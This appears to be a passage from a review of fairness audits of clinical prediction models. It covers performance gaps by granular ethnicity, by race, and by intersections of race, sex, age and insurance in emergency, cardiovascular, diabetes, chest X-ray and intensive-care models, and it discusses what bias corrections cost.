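| Black | 92,168 | 76,118 (83%) | Cape Verdean 7,588; African 4,837; Caribbean 3,625 |
| Hispanic/Latino | 35,205 | 3,070 (9%) | Puerto Rican 13,913; Dominican 8,260; Guatemalan 2,323; Salvadoran 1,482; Colombian 1,296; Mexican 1,252; South American 1,055; Honduran 995; Central American 780; Cuban 779 |
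| Asian | 18,321 | 7,215 (39%) | Chinese 7,271; Indian 1,549; Southeast Asian 1,512; Korean 774 |

The scores predicted three outcomes. About 45% of visits ended in hospital admission. About 6% had a critical outcome, meaning the patient died in the hospital or went to intensive care within 12 hours. In about 3%, the patient came back to the emergency department within 72 hours of going home.

Two of the five scores were existing clinical rules, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) and Cardiac Arrest Risk Triage (CART), which are simple sums based on vital signs and age. The other three were logistic regressions, one for each outcome, which multiply each input by a weight, add up the results and convert the total into a probability. They used 64 inputs, including age, sex, vital signs, earlier illnesses, the patient's main complaint and the urgency score that a nurse assigns on arrival,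 but not race. Movva and colleagues fitted each model 1,000 times on a random 30% of the data, tested it on the other 70%, and measured AUROC, AUPRC, the false positive rate and the false negative rate.

For every combination of outcome, measure and coarse group, they checked whether at least one granular group differed significantly from the coarse group that contains it. With the three trained models, at least one did in 34 of the 48 combinations. This included all 12 combinations for the false positive rate, but only 6 for AUROC.

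AUPRC was significantly lower for Brazilian patients than for White patients as a whole on all three outcomes. Among Asian patients, Koreans and Southeast Asians were often the outliers. The admission model did worse for South American, Colombian and Mexican patients than for Hispanic patients overall, and better for Salvadorans.

To reduce false positives, the researchers multiplied each p-value by 312, the number of comparisons. But they probably underestimated the random variation in the trained models' results. All 1,000 test sets came from the same records and overlapped heavily, so the results varied less than they would have across 1,000 new samples of patients. For a simple rate, the spread would be about a third too small. Some of the weaker findings may therefore be due to chance. For NEWS and CART, the researchers used a resampling method without this problem, and those scores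 also differed significantly between granular groups.

### Comparing the spread within and between coarse groups

Most audits of medical software compare coarse groups with one another. To find out how much these audits miss, Movva and colleagues compared the variation in measures such as AUROC between coarse groups with the variation within them. They calculated the variation between groups as the standard deviation across the four coarse groups. For the variation within groups, they took the standard deviation across the granular groups inside each coarse group, then averaged the four results with equal weight.

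The spread within coarse groups was larger than the spread between them for 9 of the 12 combinations of outcome and measure, and in some cases more than twice as large. Auditing these models by coarse group alone would usually have missed more variation than it found.

Such a comparison is unfair to small groups, because their estimates vary widely even if the model performs equally well for everyone. At a revisit rate of 3%, for example, the 779 visits by Cuban patients would include only about 23 revisits. The researchers therefore shrank the coarse groups until they were on average as small as the granular ones and recalculated the "between" figure. It became less certain but was still smaller than the "within" figure for the same pairs of outcome and measure.

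The check reduces the problem but does not quite remove it. The 26 granular groups averaged about 15,000 visits, but half had fewer than 2,000, and the smallest groups add the most noise. The variation within coarse groups is probably real, since so many individual differences passed a strict test, but its size relative to the variation between coarse groups is less certain.

### Why the scores worked differently

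Movva and colleagues found little sign that models served small groups badly because they saw too few examples in training, a problem that more data could fix. Group size did not correlate significantly with any of the four measures for admission or critical outcomes, and for revisits it correlated only with AUPRC and the false positive rate. The models also reached their best overall accuracy with only 30% of the data.

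Base rates, the share of visits with the outcome, explained more of the variation in performance. Across the 26 groups, they had a Spearman correlation of 0.56 to 0.88 with AUPRC, the false positive rate and the false negative rate. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and equals 1 if they are identical. Many of the outliers, including Brazilian, Korean and Southeast Asian patients, also had unusual outcome rates.

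The hospital admitted Brazilian patients less often than White patients, and the admission model missed a larger share of the Brazilian patients who were admitted. The researchers describe this as the model underestimating Brazilian patients' risk, but, as in the rain forecast example, a perfectly calibrated model could produce the same pattern. Suppose a calibrated model gives every patient either a 20% or a 60% risk of admission and flags those at 60%. In a group where half the patients score 60%, the hospital admits 40% of the group and the model misses a quarter of them. In a healthier group where only a fifth score 60%, the hospital admits 28% and the model misses 57% of them. A lower threshold for the second group would catch more of its admissions but also cause more false alarms, and the predicted risks would not need correcting.

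Some of the predictions needed correction. Across all patients, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 2.5 percentage points for admission and under 0.3 points for the other two outcomes. The gaps were similar in most coarse groups. But in 8 of the 12 combinations of coarse group and outcome, at least one granular group had a significantly different gap. Chance alone makes this measure larger in small groups, because it averages the sizes of the errors and ignores their direction. If a group's predictions really are too high or too low, recalibrating them for that group can correct this.

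The differences in AUROC did not correlate with base rates, so base rates cannot explain them. The groups also came in with different illnesses. The hospital recorded hypothyroidism 2.9 times as often in Indian patients as in other Asian patients, and alcohol abuse 3.5 times as often in Korean patients. One type of heart failure was 9 times as common among Russian patients as among other White patients. Black patients who named a specific origin had fewer long-term illnesses than those who did not, perhaps because more of them were immigrants, who tend to be healthier than people born in the United States. If such differences were the only problem, developers could adapt a model to a population with a different mix of patients, for example by giving more weight to training cases that resemble those patients.

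The same symptom may also mean something different in different groups. To test this, the researchers fitted two regressions within each coarse group. Both gave each granular group its own constant, which raises or lowers the predictions for everyone in that group. The first used the same input weights for all granular groups, while the second gave each granular group its own. The second fitted significantly better in all four coarse groups, for both admission and critical outcomes (p < 10⁻⁶). That p-value may overstate the evidence, because the second regression adds hundreds of weights and some groups had few critical outcomes from which to estimate them.

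Tests of individual inputs found that, for critical outcomes, the weights of two inputs varied significantly among White granular groups, compared with seven among Black, eight among Hispanic and nine among Asian groups, even though there were far more White patients. One of these inputs was the nurse's urgency score. If nurses judged urgency equally well for everyone, the same score should imply the same risk in every group, but its weight varied within three of the four coarse groups. A developer would have to give an affected group its own weights, because neither more data nor a separate threshold would solve this. The hospital might also need to examine how its nurses assess these patients.

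### Who is in the groups

All these patients came to one emergency department, and Movva and colleagues warn against applying the results for any granular group to other regions. Unlike some other studies, theirs did not examine combinations of race with sex or insurance.

Only about 20% of patients named a granular group. Whether they did so did not clearly depend on the year, type of insurance or means of arrival, and nobody knows why the others gave only the broad category. Some may identify with nothing narrower, and others may not have found their group on the form. "Asian*" is therefore a mixture that probably includes some Chinese and Indian patients, so comparing it with "Chinese" does not compare two ethnic groups. "White*" covers 92% of visits by White patients, so its figures are almost the same as those for White patients as a whole. Some granular categories, such as "African"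 and "Southeast Asian", are also broad.

Assigning granular groups to coarse categories also required judgment. The researchers followed the hospital's labels and census guidelines, which classified Brazilian and Portuguese patients as White, though some scholars dispute this classification.

Admission is also a hospital decision and may not match a patient's need. If staff admitted Brazilian patients less often than equally sick patients of other backgrounds, a model that predicted those decisions accurately would repeat the unequal treatment, and none of the four measures would reveal it. Deaths and transfers to intensive care reflect a patient's condition more closely.

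### Heart disease risk in Asian and Hispanic groups

Heart disease risk calculators are simpler than most machine learning models, but doctors use them far more widely, and researchers have tested them on many patients with known outcomes. In 2023 the American Heart Association published the PREVENT equations, which estimate a person's ten-year risk of heart attack, stroke and heart failure from age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol, kidney function, diabetes, smoking and medication. Unlike the older pooled cohort equations, they do not use race. Khan and Eaton report in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* that the 2026 American cholesterol guideline recommends PREVENT in place of the older equations.

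The predicted percentage determines how aggressively doctors should lower a patient's cholesterol. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Lower Sooner* (2026), patients with a ten-year risk of 10% or more should take medication to bring LDL cholesterol below 70 mg/dL, while those with a risk of 3% to 10% should aim for below 100 mg/dL. An overestimate can therefore lead to stronger treatment than the guideline recommends for a patient's actual risk.

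Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander*, applied the equations to 542,848 members of Kaiser Permanente, a health care provider in Southern California, and compared the predictions with outcomes from 2009 to 2019. In the table, a ratio of 1.18 means the predicted risk was 18% too high on average. The full version of PREVENT adds blood sugar, a urine test for kidney damage and neighborhood poverty to the inputs of the base version. The C index is similar to AUROC but accounts for when events happen.

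| | People | Predicted/observed, base | Predicted/observed, full | C index, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 424,277 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.764 |
| Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander | 7,716 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.757 |
| Asian, all | 110,855 | 1.18 | 0.96 | 0.773 |
| Chinese | 13,874 | 1.29 | 0.99 | 0.806 |
| Filipino | 35,490 | 1.06 | 0.91 | 0.760 |
| Japanese | 5,226 | 1.23 | 0.98 | 0.757 |
| Korean | 5,843 | 1.39 | 1.07 | 0.748 |
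| South Asian | 9,793 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.761 |
| Other Southeast Asian | 5,197 | 1.04 | 0.83 | 0.755 |
| Vietnamese | 8,524 | 1.23 | 0.97 | 0.738 |

The base version was nearly right for Filipino and Southeast Asian patients but overestimated Korean patients' risk by 39%. The average of 1.18 for all Asian patients hides this difference. Chinese patients had the highest C index, meaning the equations ordered patients by risk most accurately within this group, but they also had the second-highest overestimate. An audit that reported only the C index would have listed them as the best-served group.

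The cholesterol guideline uses the equation that predicts only heart attack and stroke. The base version of that equation overestimated risk by more, with ratios of 1.50 for Korean, 1.49 for Chinese and 1.13 for Filipino patients. If those ratios held at every level of risk, a predicted risk of 10% would mean an actual risk of about 6.7% for a Chinese patient and 8.8% for a Filipino patient.

The equations underestimated Pacific Islanders' risk by 14%. Many datasets combine Asian people with Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, which would have hidden this error because the merged group would have had a ratio of about 1.15, suggesting a modest overestimate for everyone.

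Au and colleagues suggest that the extra information in the full version may improve calibration, because the ratio of predicted to observed risk for Asian patients falls from 1.18 to 0.96. But the full version lowered the average prediction in every group, by 14% to 25%. This helped groups whose risk the base version had overestimated and increased the error for White patients, whose predicted risk was only 63% of the observed risk. The differences among the Asian groups hardly changed. The highest ratio was 1.34 times the lowest in the base version and 1.29 times in the full one. This may be partly because most patients had no record of the two extra medical tests.

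A study in Northern California found a similar overall pattern but a different order. Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, used the records of 361,778 primary care patients at Sutter Health, a hospital and clinic network. The equations predicted that 5.8% of Hispanic patients would develop cardiovascular disease, and 5.5% did. For Asian groups, the equations overestimated risk by 23% (Japanese patients) to 54% (Chinese patients). Among Chinese patients, 3.0% developed the disease, so the average prediction was about 4.6%.

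These overestimates are probably too large, because the predictions cover ten years while the observed rates appear to be the share of patients who fell ill during follow-up, which averaged about eight years. If Chinese patients had kept falling ill at the same pace for ten years, about 3.6% would have developed the disease, and the overestimate would have been about 30%. Au and colleagues used a method that allows for patients who leave early, and found an overestimate of 29%.

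Yan and colleagues concluded that PREVENT predicts accurately across diverse Asian and Hispanic populations, based partly on the calibration slope. A slope of 1 means that observed risk rises in step with predicted risk, but it does not show whether predictions are too high by the same amount for everyone. Asian Indian patients had a slope of 0.99, which they described as the best calibration of any Asian group, yet these patients' predicted risk was at least 23% higher than the observed rate.

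The two studies agree that the base version overestimates risk for Chinese Americans, but they disagree about Filipinos. The predictions were nearly right for Filipino patients at Kaiser, while at Sutter the slope was only 0.77. Sutter excluded 45% of otherwise eligible patients because of missing data, and Kaiser also excluded patients with missing measurements, so neither group represents everyone in California. *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* found that in China, PREVENT underestimated risk for men and was accurate for women. A correction for "Chinese" patients based on Californian data would therefore make predictions worse for men in China.

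A comparison within the Sutter data supports the Boston finding that patients with the same measurements can have different risks. Filipino and Mexican patients were similar in age, weight, blood pressure, cholesterol, kidney function and diabetes rates, but the equations overestimated risk for Filipino patients and were about right for Mexican patients. Yan and colleagues conclude that something outside the equations affects risk. However, 46% of Filipino patients took blood pressure medication, compared with 35% of Mexican patients.

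At Sutter, the older pooled cohort equations substantially overestimated the risk of heart attack and stroke in every racial and ethnic group and subgroup, and PREVENT was more accurate in all of them. *Hispanic/Latino ethnic background and genetic ancestry in relation to atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease* found that the older equations overestimated risk for Hispanic patients overall, and most for those of Caribbean background. Removing race from the formula therefore did not make it less accurate for subgroups, although large differences between them remained.

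*Are Current Lipid Guidelines Adequate for South Asian Patients?*, a review, reports that nobody has yet done a dedicated validation of PREVENT in South Asian populations. The Californian studies did include 25,182 Asian Indian and 9,793 South Asian patients, but the South Asian group combines Indians with Pakistanis and Bangladeshis.

### Diabetes tools

Cronjé, Katsiferis and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing racial bias in type 2 diabetes risk prediction algorithms*, tested three American diabetes tools on 9,987 White and Black adults from national health surveys. For adults surveyed in 1999 and 2000, the Framingham Offspring Risk Score predicted that 7% of White and 6% of Black people would develop diabetes within eight years. In national records for those years, the figures were 5% and 8%. The score ranked the two groups in the wrong order, so a program that used it to choose people for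 prevention would have favored the group at lower risk.

The ARIC model, which uses race as an input, predicted on average 2.31 times the observed rate for White adults and 1.22 times for Black adults. The Prediabetes Risk Test had ratios of 9.51 and 5.05, but these are hard to interpret because the test flags people who may already have diabetes or prediabetes, and Cronjé and colleagues compared the share it flagged, about half of adults, with the share who developed diabetes in the next eight years.

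The study did not divide either racial group further. A single category for Asian patients could hide large differences in risk. *Prevalence of prediabetes and diabetes vary by ethnicity among U.S. Asian adults* found that diabetes was much more common among Filipino and South Asian adults than among Chinese adults, especially among those who were at a healthy weight or overweight. *Ethnic differences in the progression from prediabetes to type 2 diabetes*, a study in the Netherlands, found that people of Turkish, Moroccan and South Asian Surinamese origin were 2.0 to 2.3 times as likely as Dutch people to progress from prediabetes to diabetes, after adjustment for body mass index and other factors. A tool that assigns the same risk to everyone with the same body mass index would probably underestimate the risk of these groups.

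### Race as an input

An obvious response to such gaps is to give the model each patient's race. Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, tried this with emergency visits to the same Boston hospital. They trained two neural networks to predict admission, identical except that one also received the patient's race. The hospital's records contained 33 entries for race and ethnicity, but the researchers kept only the first word of each, which left White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and Other. Cape Verdean patients, for example, were grouped with all other Black patients.

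| | Share admitted | Sensitivity without race | Sensitivity with race | Specificity without race | Specificity with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43.5% | 64.7% | 65.4% | 82.9% | 82.1% |
| Black | 28.4% | 53.5% | 43.2% | 88.6% | 92.9% |
| Hispanic | 25.1% | 48.9% | 38.9% | 89.9% | 94.3% |
| Asian | 31.1% | 58.0% | 54.5% | 89.9% | 91.1% |

With race as an input, the model missed about 735 more of the 7,113 Black patients in the test data whom the hospital admitted, and it wrongly flagged about 774 fewer of the Black patients who went home. These changes nearly cancelled out, so accuracy for Black patients rose only from 78.6% to 78.8%. AUROC for all patients rose from 0.838 to 0.839, so a developer who looked only at overall figures would have seen almost no effect.

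Because the hospital had admitted Black and Hispanic patients less often, the model lowered their predicted risk, and fewer of them crossed the threshold. Whether this is an error depends on why the hospital admitted them less often. The lower predictions are better if these patients were less ill than their recorded symptoms suggested, but they reproduce the hospital's mistakes if staff sent home people who needed a bed. The records can't show which explanation is right. Licoppe and colleagues recommend against using race in models of this kind unless developers have first checked its effect, and suggest that race may be more useful for auditing models than for making predictions.

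The simplest way to add race is to give each group its own constant. In a logistic regression, the predicted probability p for a patient in group g then satisfies

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + c_g

where the x's are the patient's measurements, the b's are their weights and c_g is the group's constant. Two patients from the same group have the same c_g, so the constant never changes which of them scores higher, and the group's own AUROC stays the same.

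Suppose four patients from one group have predicted risks of 60%, 45%, 30% and 20%, and the hospital admits the first and third. Of the four pairs that match an admitted patient with one who was not admitted, the model ranks three correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. A constant that halves the predicted odds of admission lowers the predictions to 43%, 29%, 18% and 11%. The AUROC stays at 0.75 because the order is the same. But with a threshold of 50%, the model flags one of the two admitted patients before the change and neither afterward.

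Movva and colleagues made the same point about both AUROC and AUPRC. The rule applies to adding a constant to a finished model. Also refitting all the weights can slightly change the order of patients within a group, and a neural network can reorder them by combining race with other inputs. Each racial group's AUROC could therefore have changed in the 2026 experiment, but Licoppe and colleagues reported AUROC only for all patients together. That overall AUROC can change when a model adds group constants, even though each group's own AUROC does not.

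Scaling by a constant can correct predictions that are too high or too low on average, which is the main problem with PREVENT, but the constant has to fit the group. Dividing every Asian patient's predicted risk by 1.18, the average overestimate at Kaiser, would improve the ratio of predicted to observed risk from 1.39 to 1.18 for Korean patients and from 1.29 to 1.09 for Chinese patients. But the ratio would fall from 1.06 to 0.90 for Filipinos and from 1.04 to 0.88 for other Southeast Asians. The correction would underestimate risk for Filipinos, who were the largest named Asian group in the study and had the highest rate of heart disease and stroke.

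Britain's QRISK3 calculator uses nine ethnic categories instead. *Dyslipidaemia and cardiovascular risk*, a review of the evidence on South Asians, reports that the calculator multiplies their estimated risk by 1.3 to 1.7, depending on sex and country of origin. The review argues that the calculator probably still underestimates their risk, especially women's, and that a label like "Indian" is itself too broad. Like a constant, a multiplier cannot improve the ranking of patients who share it.

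Ranking patients more accurately within a group requires new information about them or separate input weights for that group, as in the second Boston regression. Estimating separate weights takes far more data than estimating a single constant. At the overall rate of 6%, the 779 visits by Cuban patients would include about 47 critical outcomes, far too few to estimate 64 weights reliably.

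## Clinical models compared across combinations of race, sex, age and insurance

Hospitals that don't record whether an Asian patient is Korean or Filipino still record sex, age and, in the United States, insurance. Researchers have combined these attributes with race to audit software that reads X-rays or predicts hospital admissions or deaths. Much of the data comes from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, the hospital where Movva and colleagues found large differences within single racial categories.

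### Sick patients whose X-rays the software called clear

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained a neural network on each of three public collections of chest X-rays: 371,858 images from Beth Israel Deaconess, 223,648 from Stanford Hospital and 112,120 from the clinical center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They trained a fourth on all three combined. Software had extracted the disease labels from radiologists' written reports, and an image with no disease label counted as "no finding".

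The researchers measured the underdiagnosis rate, which is how often a network predicted "no finding" for images that had a disease label. They also call it a false positive rate, because "no finding" is the predicted label, but with respect to disease it is a false negative rate. They chose this measure with triage in mind, because a sick patient labeled healthy gets low priority, whereas one labeled with the wrong disease still gets attention.

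The researchers used one threshold for all groups, chosen to give the highest F1 score (an average of precision and sensitivity). In the Boston data, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women than for men, and higher for patients who were Black, Hispanic, under 20 or on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) than for other groups. Patients in more than one of these groups often had even higher rates. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. The researchers excluded groups with 15 or fewer members, and the smallest remaining groups did not always have the worst results.

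Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in the Stanford and pooled data. In the NIH data, the highest rates were among men and patients over 80. The researchers suggested that the small number of very old patients might partly explain this, and noted that the NIH center admits only people with illnesses its scientists are studying. Only the Boston collection recorded race and insurance, so the findings on race come from one hospital.

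In the groups where the networks more often called sick patients healthy, they also less often called healthy patients sick. If the networks had just been worse at reading these groups' X-rays, they would have made more errors of both kinds. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the networks were biased toward labeling under-served patients healthy.

### Base rates, thresholds and labels

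Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) objected in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that different base rates can produce such gaps. In the Stanford data, 7% of white women over 40 had no finding, compared with 9% of Black women over 40, 15% of white women under 40 and 21% of Black women under 40. If healthy lungs are more common in a group, more of its images will look healthy, including some from sick patients.

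A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a network sorts images into "clear-looking" and "doubtful". In both patient groups, 60% of the clear-looking images and 4% of the doubtful ones are healthy. The network labels every clear-looking image "no finding".

| | 1,000 older women | 1,000 younger women |
|---|---|---|
| Clear-looking and healthy | 30 | 150 |
| Clear-looking but sick | 20 | 100 |
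| Doubtful but healthy | 38 | 30 |
| Doubtful and sick | 912 | 720 |
| Sick patients called healthy | 20 of 932 (2%) | 100 of 820 (12%) |
| Healthy patients called sick | 38 of 68 (56%) | 30 of 180 (17%) |

The network is perfectly calibrated for both groups, yet its underdiagnosis rate is six times as high for younger women. It also overdiagnoses them less often, the same pattern that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found. This pattern rules out random noise as the explanation, but not differences in base rates. In the Stanford figures, base rates differ far more by age than by race, so they explain the gap for young patients better than the gap for Black patients.

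The remedy for a gap depends on its cause. If groups differ only in age or in how common disease is, a developer can reweight the training data or adjust the thresholds. But if doctors have overlooked disease in some groups, similar images will carry a disease label in one group and "no finding" in another. Bernhardt and colleagues argue that the best and perhaps the only solution is then for experts to relabel the images.

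They also argue that the study could not tell these causes apart, because its test images carried the same kind of labels as its training images. A network that had copied the doctors' bias would agree with the biased test labels and could look fair, while correct detections of disease the doctors had missed would be scored as errors. These apparent errors would count as overdiagnosis, however, so they cannot by themselves explain a higher underdiagnosis rate.

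The labels also contain mistakes. Compared with radiologists on Stanford images, the labeling software had an F1 score of only 0.76 for "no finding", where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Bernhardt and colleagues consider such errors a particular concern for small intersectional groups.

Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) raised a further objection in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*. Age is one such confounding factor. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already left Medicare patients out of their charts because Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, is so closely tied to age. Medicaid patients may likewise have a higher underdiagnosis rate partly because they are younger. Combining race with insurance does not solve this, because each subgroup still mixes patients of different ages.

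Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues replied in *Nature Medicine* to both critiques. They had anticipated some of the objections in their original paper, where they accepted that labels taken from clinical records may already contain doctors' biases. They also argued there that a classifier which misses disease more often in one group disadvantages that group, even if the cause is a lower rate of disease.

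The paper questioned giving each group its own threshold. The number of thresholds grows exponentially with the number of attributes, and small groups provide too little data to set them accurately. Equalizing both underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis can require deliberately worsening the classifier for some groups. Equalizing underdiagnosis alone is easy, but it can open a large gap in overdiagnosis.

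*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) reproduced part of this pattern in a model that learns from images paired with text. On the Boston X-rays, the underdiagnosis rate again varied more across intersectional groups than across single groups. The rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points. Each of these groups had more than 25,000 images, so chance cannot explain the gap, but different base rates might.

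*(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, from 2024, tested software that learns what normal X-rays look like and flags those that differ. On the Boston images, the software performed better for men than for women, about equally well for Black and white patients, and better for young patients than for old ones. The age result is the opposite of the 2021 study's, although the two studies measured performance differently. The gap between men and women remained even when the training data had equal numbers of each, so more data on women would not necessarily have closed it.

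### Thirty combinations in intensive care

Age and insurance also complicate the most detailed intersectional audit of a model that predicts deaths. Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (*Beyond Demographic Balance*, 2026) used intensive-care records from MIMIC-IV, a public database of patients at Beth Israel Deaconess. They trained a neural network on 17,883 stays and tested it on 4,400 others, in which 494 patients died. Five ethnic categories, two sexes and three types of insurance (Medicare, Medicaid and other) gave 30 groups. The smallest had 9 patients and the largest 817, and half had five deaths or fewer.

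The table shows the combinations with at least 100 patients and five deaths. The figures are for a version of the network that the researchers partly retrained on equal numbers of patients from each combination. This version flagged anyone with a predicted risk above 50%.

| Ethnicity | Sex | Insurance | Patients | Deaths | Deaths flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Women | Medicare | 113 | 18 | 17 (94%) | 12% |
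| Black | Women | Other | 106 | 5 | 2 (40%) | 19% |
| "Other" | Women | Medicare | 129 | 24 | 22 (92%) | 37% |
| "Other" | Women | Other | 117 | 27 | 26 (96%) | 21% |
| "Other" | Men | Medicare | 153 | 26 | 26 (100%) | 34% |
| "Other" | Men | Other | 207 | 27 | 27 (100%) | 23% |
| White | Women | Medicare | 680 | 86 | 61 (71%) | 22% |
| White | Women | Other | 543 | 41 | 28 (68%) | 15% |
| White | Men | Medicare | 797 | 101 | 79 (78%) | 23% |
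| White | Men | Other | 817 | 64 | 47 (73%) | 19% |

For Black patients as a whole, the network flagged 33 of 41 deaths, a sensitivity of 0.805. That average includes sensitivities of 0.944 for Black women on Medicare and 0.400 for Black women with other insurance. But the lower figure is based on only five deaths, so one more flagged death would have raised it to 0.600.

The comparisons among patients in the "Other" ethnic category are based on much more data. Their overall false positive rate was 28%, but it was about 35% for those on Medicare and 23% for those with other insurance. Within each insurance group, women and men differed little. Most Medicare patients are 65 or older, so the insurance gap may reflect age, which the audit did not include as an attribute. If so, the network gave more false alarms for older patients, and a comparison by age group would have shown this more directly.

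The "Other" category is hard to interpret. In it, 17% of patients died, compared with 10% of white patients and 9% of Black patients. Researchers who use this hospital's records sometimes put patients whose ethnicity could not be obtained under "Other". If Al Noman and colleagues did the same, the category may include many patients who arrived too ill to answer questions.

The network flagged 75% of deaths among white patients, and between 68% and 78% in the four large combinations. The differences were smaller than among Black patients, but each combination's figure is based on 41 to 101 deaths. The network's sensitivity was lower for white patients than for Black patients or those in the "Other" category, and it missed 77 of the 304 deaths among white patients. Someone who audited only the groups with a history of poor care would have overlooked the group with the most missed deaths.

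### Correcting for race and sex separately

A developer who finds that a model performs worse for Black women could correct it for race and for sex separately, and hope that Black women benefit from both corrections. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach. Its models predicted admission from information available when a patient arrived in the emergency department, so that staff could start looking for a bed before a doctor made the decision. The data covered 160,016 visits at Beth Israel Deaconess and 22,222 at Boston Children's Hospital.

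The admission rates at Beth Israel Deaconess suggest why separate corrections might not be enough.

| Share of visits ending in admission | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 27% | 48% |
| Asian | 29% | 43% |
| Black | 11% | 18% |
| Hispanic | 10% | 20% |
| White | 36% | 42% |

The hospital admitted men more often than women in every group, but the difference was 6 percentage points among white patients and 21 among American Indian and Alaska Native patients, so a single adjustment for sex cannot match both.

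Lett and colleagues compared uncorrected models, models corrected for race and sex separately, and models corrected for each combination of the two. They tried two kinds of correction. Multicalibration, a method from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, adjusts a finished model's predictions until they match the observed rates in every chosen group. The other method changes the training to lower the false negative rate of the worst-served group while keeping the model accurate overall. They repeated each experiment 100 times, training on a random half of the data and testing on the other half.

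The table gives averages across the intersections. Calibration error is the average difference between predicted and observed admission rates, in percentage points.

| | No correction | Race and sex separately | Each combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, Beth Israel Deaconess | 8.3 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Calibration error, Boston Children's | 11.1 | 8.6 | 8.0 |
| False negative rate, Beth Israel Deaconess | 14.2% | 13.2% | 12.5% |

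Correcting for each attribute separately reduced calibration error in the intersectional groups by half as much as correcting for combinations did among adults, and by about four-fifths as much among children. Correcting for race alone helped more than correcting for sex alone. But some gaps shrank only with the correction for combinations, and even that left sizable errors.

Correcting each combination, rather than each characteristic separately, lowered the false negative rate for the worst-served groups, from 21.8% to 20.6% for American Indian and Alaska Native men and from 20.5% to 19.2% for Asian men. The rate also fell for white women, the largest group, from 16.1% to 15.3%. For Asian men, the calibration error fell from 9.1 to 6.2 points. Overall AUROC stayed within 0.01 of the uncorrected models', so the narrower gaps did not come from worse performance for everyone else. At Boston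 Children's, however, AUPRC fell from 0.67 to 0.64, mainly at very high thresholds.

Some of the gains are tiny, however. The Beth Israel Deaconess data contained only 82 admissions of American Indian and Alaska Native men, about 41 in each test half, so their improvement of 1.2 percentage points amounts to about half an admission. The paper reports the improvement as statistically significant (p = 0.02), but all 100 trials reshuffled the same admissions, so the p-value probably overstates the evidence, as in the study by Movva and colleagues.

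Lett and colleagues also did not compare false positive rates by group. If a model's ranking of patients hardly changes, it usually has to flag more people to miss fewer admissions, so the hospital would probably have reserved more beds for patients who went home.

Corrections can also be too strict. In the supplement by Lett and colleagues, multicalibration with a very strict tolerance made some models perform worse for intersectional groups on new data, because it had fitted chance patterns in small groups.

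### What a correction costs

In an earlier large study of clinical prediction models, Pfohl (2020) reported that penalizing differences between groups during training made the models perform worse and introduced new calibration errors. One reason these results were less favorable than later ones may be that multicalibration, unlike equalizing rates between groups, reduces accuracy only slightly.

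Another way to avoid a loss is to choose among models that are almost equally good overall. *FAIM*, a 2024 study, did this for emergency admissions at Beth Israel Deaconess and Singapore General Hospital. This reduced differences between combinations of race and sex, and the chosen models still predicted admission satisfactorily.

For medical images, whether narrowing the gap between groups lowered AUROC depended on the dataset. *Improving model fairness in image-based computer-aided diagnosis*, from 2023, trained classifiers to rank patients equally well across groups. On the Boston chest X-rays, the gap between combinations of age and sex shrank while AUROC stayed about the same. On a collection of COVID-19 images, the gap shrank but AUROC also fell, so at least part of the narrowing came from worse performance.

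### When fixing one gap widens another

Correcting a model for one attribute can make it worse for groups defined by another. In *Single-axis fairness interventions produce asymmetric cross-axis effects in clinical prediction* (2026), Yoon and Kwak took models that predict death from MIMIC-IV records, corrected them for either race or gender, and examined the effects on the other attribute and on the intersections. According to Al Noman and colleagues' summary, correcting for one attribute affected the other, and the conclusions depended on the choice of measure.

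*A Controlled Study of Fairness Interventions for Temporal Graph Transformers*, also from 2026, found the same problem when predicting intensive-care deaths in the same database. The researchers tried reweighting, which makes some patients' records count for more in training. Reweighting by one attribute narrowed the gap for that attribute, but in every model they tested it widened the gap for at least one other attribute.

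One possible reason is that the attributes are correlated. In the emergency records that Lett and colleagues used, women made 66% of the visits by Black patients but 52% of those by white patients. Counting Black patients' records more heavily in training therefore also gives more weight to women's records.

*Enhancing Multi-Attribute Fairness in Healthcare Predictive Modeling* (2025) reports a similar side effect in models for substance use disorder and deaths from sepsis. Correcting for several attributes at once gave more balanced results. That fits *FairLLaVA* (Bhosale, 2026), a study of software for radiology reports, which found that the gap for an attribute shrank most when training targeted that attribute. Bhosale measured each gap while holding the other attributes fixed, which controls for some of the confounding in the earlier X-ray studies.

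A correction can narrow the gap between two groups on one measure and widen it on another. AuntMinnieEurope, a radiology news site, describes software for detecting pneumonia that had an AUROC of 0.882 for men and 0.837 for women. Developers balanced the sexes in the training data and discouraged the software from using signs of a patient's sex. The overall gap narrowed, but sensitivity, which rose for both sexes, rose more for men, so the gap in missed pneumonia grew. A hospital might still reasonably prefer this outcome to equal but lower sensitivity.

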